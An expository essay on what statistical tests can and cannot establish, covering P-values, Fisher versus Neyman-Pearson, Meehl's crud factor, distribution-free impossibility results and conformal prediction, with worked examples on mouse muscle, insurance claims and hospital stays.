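# From a statistical result to a conclusion about the world: what statistics can establish and what it leaves to judgement

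## What a statistical result says and what it leaves open

Scientists use statistics to draw conclusions from data that vary for reasons they cannot fully control. Two animals of the same strain respond differently to the same dose, and an instrument gives slightly different readings of the same sample. A difference between two groups may therefore come from a treatment or from this variation alone. Statistical methods estimate how large a difference the variation alone would produce. They rely on a statistical model, a set of assumptions that assigns probabilities to the data an experiment might yield.

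A statistical inference is a conclusion about the quantities in such a model. A scientific inference is a conclusion about the real system, which a researcher draws from data, theory, controls and other evidence. Researchers often take the step from the first to the second without noticing. The pharmacologist Michael Lew (2019) argued in *A Reckless Guide to P-values* that this step requires knowledge that no statistical calculation contains. The psychologist Edwin Boring (1919) had made a closely related argument in *Mathematical vs. Scientific Significance*.

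### One experiment and its model

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a compound makes muscle tissue contract more strongly. It applies the compound to tissue from six mice and an inactive control solution to tissue from six others, and it measures the force of each contraction. The force averages 84 units with the compound and 60 with the control. Within each group the standard deviation, a measure of how far readings typically lie from their average, is about 10 units.

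The laboratory compares the two averages with Student's t-test, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the pen name "Student". In the model behind the test, the readings are six random draws from each of two populations, one for each condition. Both populations follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and, in the ordinary version of the test, the same standard deviation. The test is used to challenge a null hypothesis, which gives a specific value for a quantity in the model. Here the null hypothesis is that the difference between the two population means is zero.

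From the readings the laboratory calculates

$$t = \frac{D - D_0}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}$$

The numerator is $D$, the difference between the two sample averages, minus $D_0$, the difference under the null hypothesis. The denominator is how much $D$ would typically vary from one pair of samples to the next. It combines $s_p$, the standard deviation pooled from both groups, with the group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and it shrinks as the groups grow. For the mice, the denominator is 10 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or 5.77 units, so t = 24/5.77 = 4.16.

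Most textbooks leave $D_0$ out of the formula because it is usually zero. Lew keeps it in to show that the null hypothesis is only one possible value of the difference. If the laboratory cared only about increases above 10 units, it could set $D_0$ to 10 instead. The same twelve readings would then give t = 2.42, a much less striking result.

Converting t to a probability requires assuming that the null hypothesis and the rest of the model are true. If someone then repeatedly drew six readings from each population and calculated t, the values would cluster around zero and follow a known curve, Student's t-distribution. The curve's shape depends on the number of readings, not on the populations' means or standard deviation, so the laboratory can use it without knowing them. The laboratory had twelve readings and had to estimate two averages, which leaves ten "degrees of freedom", the number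 that determines which curve to use. According to the University of West Florida's *Critical Values for Student's t Distribution*, with ten degrees of freedom 5% of the values lie farther from zero than 2.228 and 0.2% lie farther than 4.144. The laboratory's t is just beyond 4.144, so P = 0.002. This counts differences in both directions, and counting only increases would halve it.

### What the P-value means, and when it is calibrated

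The P-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those the experiment produced, under a statistical model in which the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the compound does nothing and does not consider how plausible that assumption was beforehand. The value 0.002 is therefore not the probability that the compound does nothing, although it is easy to misread it that way.

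*VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI methods in physics, gives both the definition of the P-value and its long-run behaviour. If the null hypothesis is true and a researcher repeats the experiment many times, the P-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05 and about 0.2% fall below 0.002. (The spread is exactly even for continuous measurements such as force, but only approximately even for counts, where P-values tend to be a little high.) Somebody who announces an effect whenever P is below 0.05 will therefore raise a false alarm in 5% of the experiments where no effect exists. A procedure is calibrated when its stated error rates match its actual ones, provided the model's assumptions hold.

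That proviso covers how the study is conducted as well as the shape of the populations. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with no real effect, in which the researcher tested the data up to 100 times as they came in and stopped at the first P below 0.05. Each P-value was calculated correctly, but 37.6% of the studies ended in a false positive. The t-test's 5% false-positive rate applies when the researcher fixes the sample size beforehand and tests once.

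Calibration is very useful where it holds. Lew concedes that some results are too obvious to need a test, and sees the main benefit in what he calls the "maybe zone", where the evidence is fairly evenly balanced and a hopeful researcher is most likely to mistake random variation for a discovery. Suppose the compound group had averaged 68 units instead of 84. A pharmacologist who had spent a year on the compound might well see an effect in 68 against 60. But t would be only 1.39, and samples from identical populations produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Few people could estimate that figure from a graph of twelve points. In Lew's view, better use of statistics would reduce false claims in pharmacology journals, though many findings fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to false positives.

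### Two kinds of test

A researcher can use the result t = 4.16 in two ways, which come from different statisticians and serve different purposes.

Ronald Fisher popularised the significance test in the 1920s. The test uses the P-value as a graded measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, so 0.002 is stronger evidence than 0.02, and no threshold is needed. Fisher used "significant" to mean roughly that a result deserved further attention, and he did not regard a single significant result as demonstrating a phenomenon. To call a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable, he required that researchers know how to run an experiment that will "rarely fail" to give a significant result (quoted in *Minding the gap between science and statistics*, a chapter of an online course book).

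Neyman and Pearson introduced the hypothesis test in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). It is a rule for rejecting or not rejecting a hypothesis, with error rates fixed in advance. Before the experiment, the laboratory decides how often it is willing to reject a true null hypothesis, say 5% of the time, and chooses a sample size that keeps the risk of missing a real effect acceptably low. It then rejects the null hypothesis if t is farther from zero than 2.228. The observed t of 4.16 leads to rejection, and a t of 2.3 would have led to the same decision. According to Lew, the significance test concerns local evidence, or what these data show about this hypothesis, while the hypothesis test concerns global error rates, or how often the procedure would mislead over many uses.

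Neyman and Pearson asked, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had, whether certain stars that look close together in the sky form a real group. One can calculate how improbable such closeness would be if the stars were scattered at random. But distance is continuous, so any exact distance between two stars has probability zero. Since every arrangement is improbable in that sense, improbability under chance cannot by itself point to another cause. They concluded that, as far as a particular hypothesis is concerned, no test based on probability theory "can by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of it. They offered instead a rule of behaviour that would keep people who followed it from being wrong too often in the long run.

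The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, documents evidence that Pearson rejected the purely behavioural reading, although readers have sometimes taken this remark as the settled philosophy of both men. She argues that the methods grew out of an interest in learning what causes experimental results. The words "by itself" also limit the remark, since the 1933 paper assigns a large role to sound judgement and leaves the investigator to balance the two kinds of error, much as a society has to decide whether convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Despite their later hostility, neither Fisher nor Neyman and Pearson held that one test result settles a scientific question.

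Researchers often mix the two tests by calculating a P-value, comparing it with 0.05, and treating the outcome as both a measure of evidence and a decision. Patra and Jha trace a decade of argument over this habit. Some statisticians proposed lowering the usual threshold to 0.005, others proposed justifying a threshold for each study, and others proposed abandoning statistical significance. In 2021 a task force of the American Statistical Association replied that P-values and significance tests remain valid tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. Most of these proposals concern how researchers should use a P-value, while Lew's main argument concerns the model that produces it.

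### The step from the model to the mice

The argument applies to both kinds of test, and one can set it out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The properties that make a statistical result informative, such as a 5% false positive rate or the two in a thousand behind P = 0.002, hold inside a statistical model.
2. The researcher's question concerns a real system. The laboratory wants to know what the compound does to mouse tissue, and has no interest in two imaginary populations of numbers.
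3. A result from the model bears on the real system only as far as the two correspond. The system has to resemble the model's populations, the researcher has to have obtained the data in the way the sampling rule describes, and the data have to resemble the random sample in the model.
4. The calculation takes this correspondence for granted and does not establish it.
5. Conclusion: the calculation alone does not answer the researcher's question. Somebody has to supply the link, using knowledge of the statistical tool and of the system.

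The fourth premise, which a defender of formal methods would most likely attack, holds in a slightly weaker form. Analysts can test some parts of the correspondence by calculation, given further data, but somebody has to know which parts need testing. Analysts can plot the readings to see whether a normal curve is reasonable, or use a version of the t-test that allows unequal standard deviations. These checks are useful, but they can find only problems that show in the data. Suppose the technician tested all the control tissue in the morning and all the compound tissue in the afternoon, when the room was warmer, and suppose this tissue contracts harder in the warmth. The twelve force readings could be identical to those from a compound that works. A record of times and temperatures would reveal the problem, but only if somebody had known enough about muscle to keep one.

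Lew draws out what this means for a small P-value. When a laboratory obtains P = 0.002, at least one of the following has happened:

- a rare accident of random sampling has occurred;
- the null hypothesis is false, and the true value is not close to the one it specifies;
- the statistical model is faulty or does not apply, because one or more of its assumptions are wrong.

Researchers typically consider only the accident and the false null hypothesis. Fisher's own formulation, which *Minding the gap between science and statistics* also quotes, allowed only two possibilities, that the result is a freak of chance or that "the theory of random distribution" is false. Read literally, the second covers the whole model, so it includes both an effective compound and a warm afternoon. Lew's list separates these, which is the distinction that matters in the laboratory. The P-value does not divide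 probability among the three explanations. It is small because the accident would be rare if the null hypothesis and the model were both true, and it would be just as small whichever of the two were false.

The epidemiologist Ashley Naimi (2026) puts the same point in logical form in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*. The P-value measures the distance between the data and a set of assumptions that includes the null hypothesis. A large distance counts against the set as a whole. To conclude that the null hypothesis in particular is false, a researcher needs reason to think the other assumptions are all true.

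Naimi's example is a randomised trial of tofacitinib, a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a painful inflammatory disease of the spine. Neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know who was taking the drug and who was taking a placebo. But tofacitinib causes recognisable side effects and changes in blood tests, which could have revealed the treatment. The main outcome was improvement reported by the patients, so those who guessed that they were on the drug might have reported feeling better for that reason alone. Naimi does not show that this happened, but the example shows that a stricter P-value threshold would not solve the problem, because if expectation produced the difference, a larger trial with a smaller P-value would only add support for the wrong explanation.

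*On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference (2025)* extends the argument to the words statisticians use for a small P-value. Statisticians can calculate how far a data set is from what a model predicts, and the probability under the model of a distance at least that large. Calling the data "incompatible" with the model adds a judgement that a person makes from outside the model. A P-value of 0.002 is about as surprising as nine heads in nine tosses of a fair coin, but whether nine heads should make anyone suspect a coin depends partly on where the coin came from.

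Bayesian statistics, the main alternative to the methods above, has the same difficulty. It combines the data with a prior probability distribution and gives a direct probability for the quantity of interest, which the P-value does not. The statistician Robert Kass (2011) uses a small example in *Statistical Inference*. Forty-nine observations have an average of 10.2, and the model gives them a standard deviation of 1. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from about 9.9 to 10.5. A Bayesian who starts with a very spread-out prior distribution gets practically the same interval, and may say that the mean lies inside it with probability 0.95. For Kass, both statements belong to a "theoretical world" and are useful only when that world is well aligned with the one that produced the data. He locates the difficulty in the gap between models and data, "which is neither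 frequentist nor Bayesian".

Kass also warns against overreacting to Lew's argument. No model is literally true of twelve mice, and a model doesn't have to be true to be useful. He mentions a classic experiment from 1942, in which people in a dark room reported whether they had seen very faint flashes of light. The experimenters had no existing population of "yes" and "no" answers to sample from, but a model of random sampling can still be useful if the answers vary in much the way that random draws would. The researcher then has to judge whether the model is adequate for the purpose, which is a more manageable question than whether it is true.

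### Boring's objection from 1919

Boring wrote before Fisher's books and Neyman and Pearson's theory, when researchers judged a difference by dividing it by its "probable error", a measure of chance variation. He had noticed that experienced scientists often disbelieved the results. A psychologist might give a mental test to groups of men and women, find a difference that was almost certain according to the formulas, and still be convinced that it meant nothing. Boring thought the psychologist could be right even though the formulas were not wrong.

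His explanation is that the formulas compare the difference between two samples with the variation expected by chance. But the scientist wants to know about men and women in general, and the samples may misrepresent them for reasons other than chance. Suppose the men score 4 points higher and chance variation is about 1 point, but the men came from an engineering college and the women did not, which alone could account for 5 points. Testing ten times as many people from the same places would cut the chance variation to about 0.3 points and make the difference look more secure, but it would not reduce the 5 points. An error like this, which pushes results the same way each time and does not shrink with more data, is called a systematic error. The difference is "significant" because it is large compared with chance variation, even though the way the samples were chosen could explain all of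 it.

Boring added that a researcher cannot state in numbers how representative a sample is. This is too strong as a general claim, because where a census has described the larger group, a researcher can compare the sample with it on whatever the census recorded. The claim holds better for traits that nobody has measured, which are often the ones that make a sample misleading.

The objection is weaker for laboratory experiments than for psychology studies. Men and women already differ when they enter a study, but a laboratory can randomly assign which mice supply tissue for the compound and which for the control. Any peculiarity of the supplier's mice then affects both groups alike. The experiment still leaves open whether the compound would have the same effect in other mice.

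Boring left the final verdict to "the scientific intuition of the experimenter and his public", and admitted that this was not wholly satisfactory. A scientist who merely dislikes a finding can dismiss it as unrepresentative as easily as one who has good reason to doubt it, and Boring's paper offers no way to tell the two apart. A sceptic can do better by naming the factor they suspect and estimating the size of its effect. For the mice, anyone who blames the warm afternoon has to explain how a few degrees could add 24 units of force, and the laboratory can test that explanation by warming some control tissue.

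## Deciding whether a formal test fits the scientific question

Before choosing a test, a researcher has to decide what they want to know and whether a test could tell them. The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions that people ask once they have data:

- How should I interpret these data as evidence?
- What should I believe?
- What should I do?

A medical example shows how different the answers can be. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a blood test is positive for 95% of people who have it and 2% of people who don't. A positive result is strong evidence of disease, because it is nearly 50 times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one. But among 100,000 people, the test would be positive for 95 of the 100 who are ill and 1,998 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has less than a 5% chance of being ill. A doctor could reasonably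 believe that the patient is healthy and still order a scan, if the scan is cheap and the disease is dangerous.

Lew matches each question to a method. A P-value from a significance test partly answers the question about evidence. Bayesian methods address belief, because they combine the data with what the researcher thought beforehand. The hypothesis test addresses action, and it works well when the researcher has a single decision to make and has weighed the consequences of error in advance. For the mice, P = 0.002 describes the evidence. The laboratory needs more than that to decide how confident to be that the compound works, or whether to spend next year's budget on it.

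Royall preferred a different measure of evidence, based on the "law of likelihood". Data $x$ support hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A, and the ratio $p_A(x)/p_B(x)$ measures how strongly. The factor of nearly 50 in the blood test is a ratio of this kind. Mayo (2014), in *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)*, objects with an old example about playing cards. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. A trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would have made that certain, so the law favours the trick deck over an ordinary one by a factor of 52. Whatever card turns up, the law favours a trick deck of 52 copies of that card by the same factor. Royall accepted this but replied that the card is evidence for the trick deck, though too weak to overcome our belief that most decks are ordinary. Mayo thinks that a useful account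 of evidence has to consider how easily the method would have favoured a false hypothesis.

In the comments under Mayo's post, Lew agreed with most of Royall's account but wanted researchers to consider error rates as well. He compared this to choosing a car, where a buyer cares about both colour and fuel economy and gains nothing by combining them into one score. This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement in practice, since a researcher can report both the strength of the evidence and how they obtained it.

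### The scientific hypothesis and the statistical one

Suppose the laboratory thinks the compound strengthens contractions by letting more calcium into the muscle cells. This is a scientific hypothesis about a mechanism. The t-test deals with a statistical hypothesis, that one population mean is higher than the other. The proposed mechanism would raise the mean, but the compound could also raise it by slowing the removal of calcium from the cells or by making the muscle fibres more sensitive to the calcium already there. A P-value of 0.002 is evidence against "no difference" but does not help to choose among these explanations.

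The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that researchers knew this distinction but forgot it in practice. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he described how someone who finds P < 0.001 comes to feel that the theory behind the experiment has support of about 0.999. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) distinguishes statistical from theoretical false positives. A 5% error rate limits only statistical false positives, in which a researcher rejects a true null hypothesis. In a theoretical false positive, the difference is real but has nothing to do with the theory, and the researcher counts it as support anyway.

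The same gap makes a failed prediction hard to interpret. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, points out that a theory predicts nothing until the researcher adds assumptions about the instruments, the subjects and the absence of other influences. In his example, a psychologist studies how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the psychologist tells them they have failed an exam, then scores the stories they tell for signs of wanting company. But a strong student may not believe the grade and become angry, and a weak student may be used to failing. If the predicted difference does not appear, either the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong, and the psychologist cannot tell from the test which it is.

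### Why better measurements can make a test easier to pass

Meehl argued in a 1967 paper that better measurements make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in much of psychology, a contrast he called a paradox.

The difference arises because physical theories often predict a number, while psychological theories often predict only that one group will score higher than another. Physicists use the predicted number as the null hypothesis, so a significant result counts against the theory. Psychologists use "no difference" as the null hypothesis, so a significant result in the predicted direction counts in the theory's favour.

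Suppose, for example, that a mistaken physical theory predicts a value of 50 when the true value is 52, and that a psychological theory predicts that group A will outscore group B. The psychological theory has no bearing on the scores, and the true gap of 2 points is equally likely to favour either group. A physicist and a psychologist test these predictions at the 5% level, and the psychologist tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. At first their estimates have a standard error of 2, meaning that they typically miss the true value by about 2. Both researchers then reduce the standard error to 0.5.

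| Theory | Chance of passing, standard error 2 | Chance of passing, standard error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken theory that predicts a value | 83% | 2% |
| Irrelevant theory that predicts a direction | 13% | 50% |

With imprecise measurements, the physicist usually can't tell 50 from 52, so the mistaken theory survives, but precise measurements show that it is wrong. The psychologist usually finds nothing significant with imprecise measurements. With precise ones, she almost always detects the gap, and half the time it lies in the predicted direction.

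Meehl made the general argument with two imaginary urns, one containing theories and the other experiments. Someone draws from each at random and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. If true differences are almost never exactly zero, the chance of "confirming" a worthless theory approaches one half as precision improves. Meehl compared this to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

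Large, careful studies are still better than small or sloppy ones because they measure the size of a difference more precisely. If a theory predicts that size, even roughly, greater precision also makes the test of the theory harder to pass. The laboratory would test its calcium hypothesis better by predicting how much force should rise at each dose than by adding another hundred mice.

### Does everything correlate with everything?

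The paradox depends on the premise that true differences are almost never zero. Meehl reasoned that two groups of people could match exactly on a trait only if every cause of the trait had the same average in both groups, or if the differences happened to cancel perfectly.

Meehl also had data from a questionnaire that the University of Minnesota gave to 57,000 high school seniors in 1966. He and his colleague David Lykken compared the answers to 15 questions on subjects such as parents' education, birth order, religion and plans after school. All 105 pairs of questions showed a statistically significant association. When they treated each leisure activity and school club as a separate item, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% were significant. The typical variable was associated with 41 of the other 44. Some associations were easy to explain, but others were baffling. For instance,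 students with no siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. Meehl found a similar pattern in a personality questionnaire that the Mayo Clinic had given to about 25,000 people of each sex. Men and women differed on 507 of its 550 items, including whether their hands and feet were usually warm enough.

Meehl called this background of associations the "crud factor" and insisted that it is not due to sampling error. The associations are real, and a second survey of the same population would find most of them again. But with 57,000 pupils even a tiny association is statistically significant, so the survey shows that associations are everywhere, not that they are large enough to mislead anyone in a study of ordinary size.

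Meehl calculated how often a study would support an irrelevant theory. He assumed that two traits picked at random typically have a correlation of 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If a researcher divides people into those high and low on one trait, with 37 in each group, which Meehl found to be a representative size in the journals, the groups will differ on the other trait by about half a standard deviation. A test will detect this difference about 64% of the time. Since an irrelevant theory predicts the right direction half the time, it will succeed in about one study in three, rather than the one in twenty that most people would expect.

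The figure of 0.30 is the weak point. Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate information about the average correlation, and his examples of correlations near 0.40 came from scales within a single questionnaire, which tend to correlate partly because people answer them in the same way. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that a large number of variables cannot all correlate strongly with one outcome unless they also correlate strongly with each other. If they are uncorrelated with each other, at most eleven can have a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, because the squares of the correlations cannot add up to more than 1. This does not refute Meehl, because his variables share causes such as social class, but it means his one-in-three figure is an illustration for fields where traits overlap heavily and a poor guide elsewhere.

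Random assignment reduces the problem in the mouse experiment, as it did with Boring's objection. In 1967 Meehl thought the argument was still strong for experiments, since almost anything done to a person affects their attention or arousal a little. By 1990 he exempted pure experiments, although Lykken thought this too cautious. A version of the problem does apply in the laboratory, because the compound's solution might be slightly more acidic than the control, and the acidity alone might change the force by a unit or two.

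One remedy is to test against a range of differences too small to matter, an approach *Null regions* discusses in detail. Researchers can base the range on how much the effect has varied between earlier studies or, as a last resort, on the typical background correlation in their field. For the mice, setting the null hypothesis at 10 units instead of zero is a simple version of this.

### Exploring, confirming and doing without a test

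The meaning of a P-value also depends on how the hypothesis arose. If the laboratory chose this compound in advance, for a stated reason, the experiment was confirmatory. If it screened twenty compounds and then noticed that this one did best, the experiment was exploratory, and the result is a reason to run another experiment. Lew explains that the same data can't both suggest a hypothesis and test it, because data that suggest a hypothesis will always agree with it. He considers exploratory work essential and worth publishing, provided that researchers describe it as exploratory. Presenting the best compound from the screen as if it had been chosen in advance is called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known".

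Lew draws a related contrast between clinical trials and laboratory studies. A large randomised trial usually comes after years of preliminary work and has one primary question, such as whether a drug lowers mortality. Somebody has to make a decision when the trial ends, and a hypothesis test suits that purpose because it gives a yes-or-no outcome with error rates fixed in advance.

A typical pharmacology study consists of many linked experiments. The laboratory might apply the compound at several concentrations, check that its equipment detects the effect of a drug already known to strengthen contractions, and add a dye that glows in the presence of calcium. The dye would test the calcium hypothesis more severely than repeating the force measurements would, because a compound that only made the fibres more sensitive to calcium would strengthen the contraction without brightening the dye.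 These experiments are fairly cheap and quick, and each result affects the design of the next. Calling any one result "significant" or "not significant" settles little, so Lew recommends treating each P-value as one piece of evidence and drawing the conclusion from all the evidence together.

The contrast depends more on an experiment's purpose than on where it is done. A laboratory may run a final experiment to decide whether a compound should go into human trials, and Lew would want that experiment planned much like a trial, with the sample size calculated beforehand.

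Some results are so clear that they need no test. If every tissue given the compound had contracted with more than twice the force of any control, the laboratory would learn nothing useful about chance from a P-value. Lew calls this the "inter-ocular impact test", because the result hits you between the eyes. However, the size of the difference only answers doubts about random variation. An obvious difference, like a subtle one, could still be caused by a warm afternoon rather than the compound.

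In other cases the researcher needs an estimate. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, distinguishes assessing a hypothesis from estimating a quantity and saying how accurate the estimate is. If a pharmacologist already accepts that the compound works and wants to know whether the effect is big enough to be useful, P = 0.002 is of little help. The 95% confidence interval for the increase, about 11 to 37 units, is much more helpful. Its width also shows how imprecise the estimate from twelve readings is.

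### The dispute over formal inference

Lew wants researchers to use P-values more thoughtfully. Other critics want formal inference to have a much smaller role, or none, in drawing scientific conclusions. Three 2019 articles in *The American Statistician* argue for this position for different reasons.

Hubbard, Haig and Parsa argued that formal inference is meant for estimating a fixed quantity, such as the average grade of high school students in one city, from a random sample of a defined population. Most scientists study processes that will continue under conditions nobody has yet sampled, and they rarely have random samples. Hubbard and his co-authors would base scientific conclusions on results that recur across many studies, and use statistics mainly to compare the estimates.

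This argument is weaker against randomised experiments than against surveys. The twelve tissues can be divided into two groups of six in 924 ways. If the laboratory assigned them at random and the compound does nothing, each division was equally likely. Suppose all six readings with the compound were higher than all six controls. Only the exact reverse would be as lopsided, so the probability of a split this extreme is 2 in 924, or about 0.002. The calculation doesn't require a random sample or a wider population of mice. But it supports a conclusion only about these twelve tissues. To conclude anything broader, the laboratory would need the repeated studies that Hubbard and his co-authors recommend.

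Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland emphasised that any result depends on many assumptions, including that no cable was loose and that nobody mislabelled a group. They would still report P-values and intervals, but only to describe how well the data fit a set of assumptions, not to make inferences. They would leave generalisation to scientists who can draw on many studies.

In "Statistical Inference Enables Bad Science; Statistical Thinking Enables Good Science", Christopher Tong argued that most research is exploratory, so researchers usually settle on a model after looking at the data. A test within that model no longer has its stated error rate, because the researchers used the same data to help choose the model.

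Lovric, in *Unveiling the Integral Role of Statistical Inference in Scientific Advancements*, replies to all three. He surveys the uses of inference across six branches of science, from the confirmation of the Higgs boson to climate modelling, and imagines a world without it, in which nobody can reproduce results or tell causes from anecdotes. He accepts that statistical choices are partly subjective, but thinks modern methods can accommodate this. The survey is a good answer to anyone who thinks formal inference is useless, but a weaker one to these critics. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson had a detailed theory of what they should see, which is the situation Meehl thought favourable to testing. The critics would also remove less than Lovric imagines losing, since they would keep estimation, model-building and replication.

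In *Don't divorce statistical inference from "statistical thinking"*, Mayo responds to Tong by arguing that the founders of formal methods designed them as idealisations, for checking and improving ordinary reasoning. Formal logic also captures only a small part of how people argue, and nobody proposes to abandon it for that reason. She adds that researchers were never supposed to rely on a single significance test. They build a case from many partial results, and they use further tests to check the assumptions behind the earlier ones. Tong had dismissed several technical remedies because they cannot remove systematic error or uncertainty about the model. Mayo objects that this assumes a method is worth using only if it works on "automatic pilot".

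Tong replied that much of the disagreement came from different definitions. By "statistical inference" he meant estimating or testing the quantities in a statistical model. Mayo uses the term whenever someone uses data to solve a statistical problem, since the answer goes beyond the data. Suppose the laboratory plots its readings against the time of day, sees them drift upwards, adds the drift to its model and then tests the compound again. Mayo sees inference throughout this sequence, including in the judgement that the drift is real, while Tong sees it only in the last step. He welcomes the plotting and the revised model, but objects to the final P-value because it comes from the same twelve readings that prompted the revision. So when Mayo defends inference as a way of finding faults in models, she is defending something Tong also recommends. They also agree that researchers exploring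 data can take liberties that would spoil a confirmatory test. Tong accepts formal inference in large clinical trials, and conceded that he should have said in his paper that statistical inference enables bad science "most of the time" but not always.

Mayo denied that this answered her objections, and she was right that a real disagreement remains. They disagree partly about teaching. She fears that students who learn to distrust formal methods will never understand why randomisation works, while Tong thinks that much current teaching already separates the calculations from the thinking. They also disagree about whether having no measure of uncertainty is better than having an imperfect one, a question that a reviewer put to Tong. Mayo doubts that he has an adequate answer.

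Whether an imperfect P-value is still useful depends partly on the direction of its error. Choosing a model after seeing the data tends to make P-values too small. If the laboratory has tried several models and the smallest P-value it can find is 0.2, it has good reason not to announce a discovery, despite the flaws in the calculation. If the same search produces 0.002, the laboratory has much weaker grounds for a claim than that P-value would normally provide. This supports Mayo's view that the calculation is worth doing during exploratory work, but also Tong's view that a small P-value from such work can establish little until someone collects new data.

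## Choosing a method and finding out what it assumes

The t-test relies on assumptions about the populations and about how the researcher obtained the data. Statisticians have developed methods that assume far less, and some are very useful. But they have also proved that no method can answer certain ordinary questions, including one about the mean, without outside knowledge.

### Why no test of a mean works for every distribution

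Suppose an insurer wants to show that its average claim is below 150. It draws 100 claims at random. They average 60, and none is very large. The null hypothesis is that the true average is 150 or more. The insurer wants a test that wrongly rejects this hypothesis at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of claims.

The trouble comes from values too rare to appear in the sample. If one claim in 10,000 is for 1,000,000, such claims add 100 to the average, but a sample of 100 claims has about a 99% chance (0.9999^100) of containing none of them.

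At one insurer, claims average 60 and are never very large. A second insurer has the same ordinary claims plus the rare claim for 1,000,000, which raises its average to about 160. The null hypothesis is true for the second insurer, so the test may reject it in at most 5% of samples from that insurer. But 99% of those samples look exactly like samples from the first insurer. The test can therefore reject in at most about 5.05% of samples from the first insurer (5% divided by 0.99), although the average there is far below 150. If the huge claim is 100 times rarer and 100 times larger, the limit falls to 5.0005%, so the test can detect the low average hardly more often than it is allowed to reject a true null hypothesis.

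If a one-sided test of a mean, like the insurer's, has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its chance of detecting a real difference is also at most 5%, however large the difference, which makes the test useless. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved the general result in 1956, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) states it for one-sided tests.

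Confidence intervals have the same problem. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), an interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof. If a method returns a finite interval for a sample of all zeros, there is always a possible population that usually produces such samples but contains a rare value large enough to put the mean outside the interval. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes a similar obstacle for economists who look for a sudden jump at a cut-off, such as a difference in later earnings between students who just passed an exam and those who just failed. A finite sample can't distinguish a jump from a very steep but continuous rise.

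The t-test can still be useful despite the theorem, because for any one distribution with a finite variance, its error rates approach their stated values as the sample grows. But no sample size is large enough for all such distributions, and the insurer can't tell from 100 claims whether 100 is enough.

The insurer may be able to solve this problem by checking its contracts for the most a policy can pay. If that maximum is 500, a standard formula that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a 95% upper limit of about 121 for the average claim, which is low enough to show what the insurer wanted to show. If the maximum is 1,000, the same 100 claims give an upper limit of about 182, which is too high. Newer methods give tighter limits, and *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that one of them produces intervals about as narrow as possible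 in large samples. That method still requires the user to know the range in which every value must fall.

Partial knowledge helps too. Zhu and Duchi's tests assume only that values can't be negative, as with repair times or medical bills. A rare value can't pull the average of such numbers far down, so the tests can show that an average is above some level, but not that it is below some level.

Another option is to estimate a different quantity, such as the median. If the laboratory's six control readings are independent draws from the population, the range from the lowest to the highest has a probability of about 97% of containing the population's median, whatever the shape of the distribution. The range misses the median only if all six readings fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in 32. This method would not help the insurer, whose total payout depends on the mean.

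Real measurements always have limits, as the statistician Michael Evans notes in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019), where he treats infinite ranges as mathematical approximations. The pharmacologist knows that a strip of mouse muscle will not pull with a force of a million units, but that knowledge comes from experience with muscle and force gauges, not from the twelve readings. The limit also has to be fairly tight to be useful, as the insurer with the 1,000 policies discovered.

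### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, assumes less than most methods. It puts an interval around a prediction, and the interval has a known chance of containing the true value even if the prediction method is poor.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to predict how many days patients will stay. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose records were not used to build the program and calculates how far each prediction was from the actual stay. It then ranks these errors from smallest to largest and finds that the 90th is three days. For the next patient, it reports the program's prediction plus or minus three days.

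This interval has a 90% chance of containing the new patient's stay if the 99 past patients and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 might have arrived is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This result doesn't depend on the distribution of stays or the quality of the program. A bad program makes larger errors, which widens the intervals but doesn't change how often they are right.

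The Bahadur and Savage theorem does not apply to conformal prediction because the method predicts the next value instead of estimating the mean. One patient in 10,000 who stays for ten years would change the average stay, but a 90% interval does not have to include that patient.

The guarantee applies to patients on average, not to each kind of patient. If 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, the intervals could be right for 95% of adults and only 45% of children, and still be right for 90% of patients overall. The hospital can fix this by ranking the children's errors separately, if it has enough past data on children and someone has realized that age might matter. It can't do the same for every combination of age, illness and history, because most exact combinations have never occurred.

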